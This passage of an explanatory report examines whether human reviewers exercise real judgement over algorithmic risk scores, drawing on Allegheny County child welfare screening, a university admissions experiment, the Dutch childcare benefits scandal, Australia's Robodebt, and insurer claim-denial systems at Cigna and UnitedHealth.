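Screeners investigated about twice as often when the tool had understated the risk. If they had gone by the score alone, the first two rows would be the same. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose risk had been understated, compared with 15 percent of the other families in the same score band. The extra visits therefore seem to have been worthwhile, at least by the agency's standards.

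Screeners were much worse at spotting scores that were too high. They corrected for them noticeably only at the top of the scale, and even there they investigated 57 percent of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label. Some of those families probably had high correct scores too and would have been visited anyway. But the difference between 66 and 57 percent is small, given that the error can lead to an official visiting a family's home.

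The zeros may explain part of this asymmetry. A screener who had just read about three earlier cases had good reason to distrust a low score, but when a score was exaggerated, there was no missing fact for her to notice. Screeners may also have feared leaving a child in danger more than troubling a family needlessly.

A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the models would have produced with the correct records. The models could be mistaken about a child even with perfect data, and the study cannot show whether screeners noticed those mistakes. The errors were also not random, because the zeros could remove the most information about families with long records. Still, the study is good evidence that screeners relied on the call and the records as well as the score.

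Introducing the tool did change which families the county investigated, although the share of these referrals it investigated stayed at about 45 percent. Among referrals whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the investigation rate rose from 58 to 71 percent. After the tool arrived, that rate was about the same whether the displayed score was right or far too low. If the displayed score made no difference in these cases, it is unclear why introducing the tool did. Perhaps running the tool made screeners read the records more carefully, or perhaps too few referrals had scores that were far too low for a difference to show.

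### Race and the hypothetical algorithm

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions on referrals from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child scoring 15 or more. The rule would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who had the tool but made their own decisions, screened in 61.8 percent of Black children and 52.8 percent of white children, a gap of 9 points.

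The county then sent the researchers a better dataset, in which the same child was less likely to appear under several identities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score alone, cut-off at 15 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
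| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The workers' gap is still less than half the rule's. But it was almost as small before the county had a tool, so the workers may have avoided the algorithm's disparity mostly by deciding much as they had before. The size of the contrast also depends on the imaginary rule's cutoff. A rule of investigating only children with the mandatory label would have produced a gap of 11.7 points on the revised figures.

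The revised data also reversed a finding about accuracy. Cheng and colleagues had counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child went into foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if neither happened. In the original data, the score alone was accurate for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. In the revised data, the score was accurate for 48.4 percent and the workers for 50.4 percent. The researchers no longer think their analysis can establish which was more accurate, partly because an investigation can itself lead to foster care.

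Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the tool was not designed to work without people. They compare decisions before and after the county adopted the tool, using referrals from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 11 points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. Most of the change came from high-risk referrals, which the county investigates by default. Decisions also varied less between workers. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have a stake in the findings.

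These findings are compatible. Following the score alone can produce a larger racial gap than the workers' own decisions, even if using the score as advice somewhat narrows the workers' gap. But neither result shows that workers judged each case well, since a screener who tossed a coin for every call would, on average, have no racial gap.

### How workers explained their disagreements

Cheng and colleagues visited the hotline in July 2021, where they watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. In one referral, a judge had asked the county to look into a family after a child's probation hearing. The family had many earlier reports and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the tool gave it a 20. The caseworker wanted to screen out the referral because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. In another referral,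 a caller said that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool rated the family low risk, but the caseworker wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and there had been a similar one before.

Both caseworkers relied on a fact about the case that the score seemed to leave out, which is what individual judgement requires. More generally, six caseworkers and three supervisors thought the tool scored families with long records in public systems too high. One pointed out that people with private insurance see private therapists, so the county has no record of their treatment. Black families are more likely to have records in public systems, so discounting those records would narrow the racial gap, an effect that one supervisor said was unintended.

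The workers were not entirely right about how the tool worked. According to the county, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, though other records common among poor families could still have raised the score. The interviews also took place at least three years after the decisions covered by the statistics, and the researchers showed workers those statistics before asking for their thoughts. The workers' accounts are therefore weak evidence of why the gap was smaller.

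*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) gives a less flattering account of caseworkers' reasons for disagreeing with a score. It uses verbatim transcripts of their discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they explained the difference by saying that the tool gave too much weight to history and lacked context, and they seldom changed the decision.

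Reviewers can also rationalise to protect their first impression from the score. A screener who makes her recommendation before she runs the tool avoids Owen's mistake of starting from the flag. But if she then dismisses any score that disagrees with her, she is still rationalising, but in defence of her own conclusion instead of the score. "The tool doesn't know the context" is a good reason when she can name the fact that matters, as the caseworker could with the child in custody. If she can't name one, she could use the same reason to dismiss any score.

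### Criticism and current use

Some critics object to the tool predicting foster care placements and repeat reports, which depend on agencies and callers as well as parents. A family that officials watch closely has more chances to acquire a bad record. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes the concern that such structural biases become part of the score. If so, a screener who corrects a database error would not remove the bias. The writer Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform have worried that an agency short of money might eventually let such a tool decide by itself. County leaders say they never use it that way.

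The best experimental evidence in favour of risk scores comes from *Better Together?* (2025), in which Grimon and Mills randomised whether child protection workers could see a risk score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, in a pattern suggesting that it freed workers to concentrate on other important parts of the allegation. Access also narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children, but only 4 percent of the children involved with the agency were Black.

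Allegheny County has kept the tool. Allegheny County DHS describes it as in use since 2016, and Rittenhouse and colleagues still write about it in the present tense in 2026. The second version, introduced in November 2018, stopped using public assistance records and added birth records. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an investigation by an advocacy newsletter, reports that a federal disability discrimination inquiry opened in 2022 has not yet led to any published findings.

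### Two scores for the same applicant

The Allegheny scores went wrong by accident, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could not control which families received a bad one. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) could randomise scores because of predictive multiplicity, which means that two models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person. If a university has no good reason to prefer either model, which of the two scores an applicant gets is arbitrary.

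The experiment took place at a highly selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle and covered 19,545 applications. The researchers built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. They used the same method and kinds of information for both, but trained one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years' applicants. In one validation test, the models scored 86.9 and 87.8 on a measure of ranking accuracy where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. Admissions officers saw the predictions as deciles from 1 to 10, with 10 for the applicants most likely to get in.

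The two models put 73.2 percent of applicants in different deciles, and the average difference across all applicants was about one and a half deciles. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officer would see. They then compared, among applicants on whom the models disagreed,

algorithmic sensitivity = admission rate (higher score shown) − admission rate (lower score shown)

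If officers had followed the score, this difference would have been large. The 95 percent confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Model giving the higher score | Applicants | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown | Difference in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 7,166 | 4.2% | 4.5% | +0.3 (−0.7 to +1.2) |
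| Model 2 | 7,139 | 3.7% | 4.3% | +0.6 (−0.3 to +1.5) |
| Either | 14,305 | 4.0% | 4.4% | +0.4 (−0.2 to +1.1) |

A luckier draw raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, and the true effect could easily be zero. But few applicants got in, so an effect at the top of the interval would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The experiment rules out the possibility that officers mechanically followed the score, but not that it had a modest influence on them.

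If officers were deferring to the scores, we would also expect larger disagreements between the models to have larger effects. In the paper's breakdown, where Model 1 gave the higher score, the signs of the effects contradict the admission rates printed next to them. Going by the rates, the higher score went with more admissions when the models differed by two or three deciles and with fewer when they differed by five. That looks more like chance than deference, but one of the three-decile differences is large (5.3 percent admitted against 1.6 percent), which leaves some room for doubt.

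The random assignment suggests that officers and models mostly reached similar conclusions from the same applications, much as Dane County's commissioners often agreed with recommendations they had not seen. Without the random assignment, a reader might have concluded that officers were following the displayed score, because admission rates rose steadily with it.

None of this shows that the officers chose well. An officer who admitted only applicants who mentioned rowing would make the same decisions whichever score she saw, so her algorithmic sensitivity would be zero. Lee and colleagues designed the measure to work without a correct answer, because a university choosing a class has several aims and no agreed way to rank them. They also cannot tell whether officers gave the score little weight or used it but ignored modest differences, in which case they might still defer to a more extreme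 score.

### What the two offices have in common

Besides the score, screeners had the call and the databases, and admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records was a key reason screeners caught so many errors. They also note that the tool displayed only the score, without the data behind it. If it had listed the family's history, a screener might have spotted the false zeros, or she might have trusted the list and never opened the file.

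Neither score took effect by itself. The university used no cut-offs at any stage and told officers to treat the score as a rough guide to where to focus. Allegheny had a threshold that supervisors could override, but more than half of the families wrongly scored above it were still investigated. Neither study varied these conditions, so the results don't show how much each one mattered. Dane County's commissioners also heard other evidence and could disagree with the printout, but it still changed some of their decisions.

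Experience may also matter. The admissions officers were experienced, and the screeners had learned to read the records before they had scores to consult. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start the job after the tool arrives will do as well. Their data end in December 2017, and by now a screener could have worked at the hotline for ten years and never made these decisions without a score.

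## Benefits: Dutch childcare fraud flags and Australia's Robodebt

Pittsburgh's screeners could check a score against the family's records and act on what they found. Officials had less power to do this in two benefits schemes that became national scandals. In the Dutch childcare benefits office, they could read the files flagged by a risk model, but when they found a mistake, the rules left them very little to decide. Australia's Robodebt scheme took officials out of the check almost entirely, and people on benefits had to disprove debts that a computer had calculated.

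### How a childcare file reached an official

The Dutch government pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the government's share at up to 96 percent for low-income families and a third for those with high incomes. The benefits office, part of the tax administration, pays in advance and calculates each family's entitlement afterwards. This leaves the system open to abuse, and one criminal group registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fraud.

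In 2013 the office started using a "risk classification model". The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and described it in a 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model then compared new applications with those examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Each indicator carried points, and the total produced a risk score between 0 and 1. Every month the 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials for a manual check. The office also said it checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then added the highest scores below that. Low-scoring applications went through automatically.

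The score estimated whether an application was incorrect, a much wider category than fraud. The office's director said it was meant to catch mistakes early, so that families would not face large repayments at the end of the year.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Being foreign raised the risk score, though the director said it could not produce a high score by itself. The regulator confirmed that the office used the indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, when it dropped the indicator because it no longer helped predict errors. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for that. The regulator concluded that the office could have used less intrusive information and that the indicator was discriminatory.

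### What the official could decide

A Dutch official who opened a flagged file knew that the model had selected it but not why. This might have had one advantage, because she had no list of factors to copy, like the one Owen used to write his paragraph in the invented agency. But she also couldn't check the model's reasons. If a long journey to the nursery had raised the score, one phone call might have established that the nursery was next to the mother's workplace. Without knowing what had raised the score, the official had to go through the whole application or guess.

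The official reviewing a flagged case could still judge it at this stage. The tax administration told the regulator that a flag could hold back a draft decision and delay the payment, and that officials would usually ask the parents for documents. If the documents were in order, the official released the payment along with any arrears.

Many parents had a much worse experience. Eychenne, in *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*, describes a couple who had to prove in 2014 that they had spent their benefit on childcare. They sent their papers, and the office asked for more without saying which. Then it stopped the benefit and demanded that they repay several thousand euros for one year after another. Amnesty International reports that other parents also got no answer when they asked what was missing. An official who doesn't tell parents what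 she doubts is unlikely to learn the fact that would change her mind.

Once an official found a mistake, the office often reclaimed everything and stopped future payments, however small the mistake was. A missing signature on the childcare contract was enough, as was a late or incomplete payment of the family's own contribution.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the government covers 90 percent. The family receives €10,800 and has to contribute €1,200, but pays only €1,000. If the office recalculated the benefit on the €11,800 the nursery received, the family would be entitled to €10,620 and would have to repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing approach, it had to repay the full €10,800. A poorer family with the same shortfall would have to repay even more, because the government had covered a larger share of its costs.

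Officials could label a parent a fraudster for even a minor error. If a parent with that label had also received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000, the office by default added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without verifying it. Parents with the second label could not repay in instalments. The family in the example would have crossed both thresholds. Its €200 shortfall had become a €10,800 debt only because of the all-or-nothing approach, and the office would then have treated the size of the debt as a sign of bad intent. Amnesty International says the office used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster.

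A conscientious official could therefore have read the whole file, found that the parents had miscounted by a month, and sent the same bill. She would have judged whether there was an error, but not what the consequence should be.

She also had reasons not to look for a way around this. The tax authorities had to show that their fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs, which gave them an incentive to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was correct. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, supported the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could set the benefit in proportion to what parents had paid. Before then, an official who asked the family for only €180 would have gone against the case law.

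### How much harm the model caused

Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent officials about 8,400 files from 2013 through 2019. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The monthly figure may have varied, and the office's 0.8 rule might have produced more files, but the model probably did not select most of these families.

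Officials found many suspects themselves. A separate team, set up in 2013, looked for organised fraud, often by investigating childcare providers. Staff searched the databases by nationality for this work. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials also referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". The regulator found that these searches, which were not prompted by a score, were discriminatory too.

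The model made foreign parents more likely to be checked, but the law and the office's own practices were the reason a check could ruin a family. If the office had picked files at random instead of using the model, a family with an unsigned contract could still have lost everything. If it had kept the model but reclaimed money in proportion to the error, foreign parents would still have faced more than their share of checks and delays, but few would have gone bankrupt over a missing €200.

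### Experiments with Dutch citizens and civil servants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, call the Dutch childcare scandal a textbook example of a biased algorithm combined with biased officials. They had already begun testing how people in the Netherlands respond to algorithmic advice, and their results only partly fit that description.

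In each of their three studies, participants acted as members of a school board who had to let go one of three new teachers on trial. For each teacher, a table gave a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. All read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. The researchers made sure that the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

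| Participants | Number | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Citizens, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whether an algorithm or a human expert had produced the score. Citizens treated advice from the two sources about equally, while civil servants were significantly less willing to follow the algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, meaning that people did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. About one citizen in nine followed the algorithm against the written evaluation. This was not clearly a mistake, because the task had no correct answer and someone who believed the 95 percent figure had a good reason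 to trust the score.

The second and third studies also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For the others, she had a typical Dutch surname. Among the 792 citizens of Dutch descent in the second study, 12.3 percent followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent against the one with the Dutch name.

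This is fairly weak evidence. The difference is statistically significant in the planned one-sided test (p = 0.042), but not in the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). It also came mostly from people who thought consultants had produced the score, among whom the gap was 6.7 points, compared with 1 point among those who thought an algorithm had. The study was too small to establish that these gaps really differ, but it gives little reason to think that algorithms make people's prejudices worse.

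The civil servants showed the opposite pattern: of the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0 percent followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3 percent against the one with the Dutch name. They answered the survey in February 2021, a few weeks after the childcare scandal brought down the Dutch government. About a third of all participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the algorithm and the consultants was not statistically significant.

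Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, at least for a while. They acknowledge that participants may instead have wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly since the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody had asked civil servants the same questions before the scandal.

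The school board task was also much easier than reviewing a benefits file. Participants saw the contrary evidence in the same small table as the score and were free to act on it. A Dutch benefits official usually had to get that evidence from the parents, and even then it might not have changed what the parents owed. The experiments are evidence that people can resist a score when they are given a reason to, but the benefits office rarely gave its officials one.

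### Robodebt

Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than a model that learned from past cases. Australia's Department of Human Services wanted to find people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. People reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they did not.

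Suppose a student earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total, and claims no benefits during that time. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she has no work, claims benefits and correctly reports no earnings. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and counts A$1,000 as her earnings in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits.

To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the first A$100 of earnings in a fortnight does not affect the benefit, and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The system then calculates an overpayment of

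0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 per fortnight

and a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. She actually owes nothing.

Another student might actually have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while he was claiming. His annual income would also be A$26,000, and if he claimed in the same 13 fortnights, averaging would produce the same debt, but this student would owe it. Anyone could tell the two students apart by checking a single payslip from the right month.

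Before Robodebt, compliance officers talked to recipients, examined the file and used their legal powers to get information from employers, according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report republished by Self-Employed Australia. The department had used averaging before, but only "relatively seldom" and usually by agreement, according to the commission's findings as quoted in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from the tax figures without confirmation from either the employer or the recipient, and could add a 10 percent penalty.

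A recipient could still correct the error, but only if she understood the letter and had the documents. The scheme covered income back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips more than five years old. Her former employer was more likely to have them, and the department had the power to ask for them, while she could only hope for a reply. If she ignored the letter because she knew she had reported her income honestly, she got a debt.

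Irregular earnings are common among people who move in and out of benefits. Peter Whiteford, an economist who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A mismatch between the two sets of figures could still have been a good reason to open a file, but the department wrongly treated it as enough to establish a debt.

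### What happened to the people who objected

Some public servants saw the problem before the scheme began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) names Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, who expressed reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. Other staff told the Royal Commission anonymously that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

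In 2014 lawyers had also advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal.

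By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism, and the department paused it in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme and concluded in April that it complied with the law. The department then resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a second official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

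Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal for benefit disputes rejected income averaging in many cases. A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt, but the department kept using the same calculation for everyone else. It stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law.

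This makes it doubtful that a reviewer at the end of the process would have been enough to fix Robodebt. The reviewer would have needed both evidence and permission to act on it. An officer with a payslip could have cleared the first student, but one whose managers had told her that the average was adequate proof might have signed the debt notice, much as Dutch officials sent out bills for the full amount.

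### Compensation and newer systems

In November 2019 the Australian government announced it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

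The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in 2026. The anti-corruption commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions in its investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings. It also made no new recommendations, saying the government had already changed how it prepares budget proposals and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Those reforms should make it harder to hide a legal problem from ministers, but they do not set how closely an official must look at a case before the state claims a debt.

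The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the office had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021 it had paid 19,000 of them. Amnesty International criticised the fixed amount for ignoring individual circumstances. But assessing each family's losses is slow, and some parents faced years of waiting.

The data protection authority also fined the finance minister €2.75 million, Computable reported. The tax administration had told the authority in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select childcare applicants for extra checks. In 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that the administration's statements had not been accurate and complete, so for almost two years even the authority had a wrong account of how files reached officials.

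Journalists and campaigners have since examined other benefit systems. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model that the city of Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for investigation, and reports that small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayments and the loss of all benefits. In Denmark, Amnesty International warned that fraud algorithms put welfare recipients at risk of excessive monitoring and discrimination, according to Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024). Neither investigation was an official audit, and both were mainly about whom the systems single out. An auditor could test whether officials judge the flagged cases by mixing in unflagged files, hiding the flags, and having a second official decide them all again.

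## Health insurance: doctors who sign denials in bulk

Under Robodebt, the Australian government could claim a debt without an official examining the case. American health insurers usually can't refuse payment on medical grounds that way, because many states require one of the insurer's own doctors, called a medical director, to review the claim first. This review protects patients only if the doctor considers the case. The main question in lawsuits against two large insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, is whether their doctors did so.

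### How a claim reaches a doctor

Insurers decide at three stages whether to pay for care. In prior authorisation, the patient's doctor asks the insurer to agree to pay before treatment starts. In a continued-stay review, the insurer decides whether to pay for more days in a nursing or rehabilitation facility. In claims review, it decides after the treatment whether to pay the bill. At each stage, software can compare the request with the insurer's rules and approve it without human review. According to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, an insurer that wants to deny a claim typically has a nurse screen it and a medical director review it.

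The medical director matters most when the insurer wants to refuse coverage because the care was not medically necessary. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, use an automated system to block wrongly coded claims, but not to reject claims on medical grounds. Unlike a coding error, medical necessity depends on the patient, so the same blood test can be pointless for one person and essential for another.

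A medical director who signs such a denial therefore certifies that a doctor considered the patient's case and found the care unnecessary. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their expertise. California's regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation, and Maryland's law on employers' group plans requires the insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible in each case. These standards describe something close to individual judgement, but they set no length of time for it.

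### Cigna's PxDx

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna had hired to find savings, worked with his team to list tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for them. Software compared each claim with the list. If the diagnosis did not match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed denials in batches. Former Cigna doctors said they did this without opening the patients' files, and one said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

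According to Cigna's internal records, its doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in bulk over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, a doctor could read about five words per claim.

The average may understate how much a doctor could take in, since she might glance down a list before signing it. But the monthly totals suggest she had little time to do more than that. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days in those months and did nothing else, she had about nine and a half seconds per claim. That might be enough time to compare two codes, but not to read a medical record. The table shows how many full-time doctors Cigna would have needed to handle her claims at a slower pace.

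| Time per claim | Total hours for 121,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 seconds | 40 | 0.1 |
| 30 seconds | 1,008 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 10,083 | 32 |
| 15 minutes | 30,250 | 95 |

A review time of 1.2 seconds practically rules out individual judgement, because the reviewer has no time to read the facts. Fifteen minutes would not prove that she judged the case, since she could spend them rationalising, as Owen did. A short review also doesn't show that the denial was wrong. Muney said the system picked out claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and if the list was good, most of the denials could be correct.

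Cigna wrongly denied a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Dopke, a Cigna doctor, signed a letter refusing to pay, which said the test was not medically necessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. That reasoning would rule out payment for any test that finds a patient's first deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor who had read his medical record decided that it was justified, and Cigna paid.

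The second doctor may have been rationalising or applying a bad rule. Either way, van Terheyden's symptoms were not considered, even though a named doctor had given a reason.

Cigna also had a financial reason not to review the files. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so reviewing each claim carefully could have cost more than the denials saved. Without bulk denials, Cigna would probably have kept paying for cheap tests like this one.

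Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays but don't stop anyone from getting care. In court, the company called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

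In its formal answer to a lawsuit in California, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. If PxDx had only checked codes, it would matter much less whether a doctor had read the file.

The court in that lawsuit has not yet ruled on whether PxDx was lawful. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but let other parts of the case continue, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. He also found that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. So a patient may not be able to tell from a denial whether PxDx was involved.

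Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides signed. Both sides are sharing witnesses with a second PxDx case in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the California plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent 3 million members. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027.

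### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns a prediction rather than a list of codes. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide Medicare benefits. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care for members who leave hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation. A tool called nH Predict compares a new patient with about six million others in a database and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need this care.

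*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, summarises the complaint. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement.

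The newsletter also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. Employees who missed it risked discipline. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth pressed employees to use the technology to cut costs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*.

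If the target existed and applied to an employee's patients as a group, it would have left little room for exceptions. For example, 25 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each have a total of 500 predicted days, so a 1 percent margin is five days for the whole group. One patient who needed an extra week would exceed that margin by two days, and another patient would have to leave early to make up the difference.

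UnitedHealth Group's lawyers describe a different process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). They say that care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but cannot deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that a stay is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director. According to the lawyers, the director reviews the patient's clinical information individually, applies Medicare's criteria and does not rely on nH Predict. The company has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, who receive eight to twelve weeks of training.

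But the lawyers also say that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. The tool could therefore affect denials by influencing which cases reach the medical directors and when, even if every director judges carefully. If two patients recover equally slowly, but one has a predicted stay of 18 days and the other 30, the first may be reviewed, and possibly referred, well before the second. A coordinator under pressure to meet a target might also refer more of the doubtful cases.

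The court has not decided which account is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on UnitedHealth's statement in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review it promised. On that theory, a member could have a claim without proving that a proper review would have changed the result.

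In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how it evaluated and paid coordinators. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves open whether the company used the tool to decide coverage. It also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, we can't tell from the increase which of them caused it.

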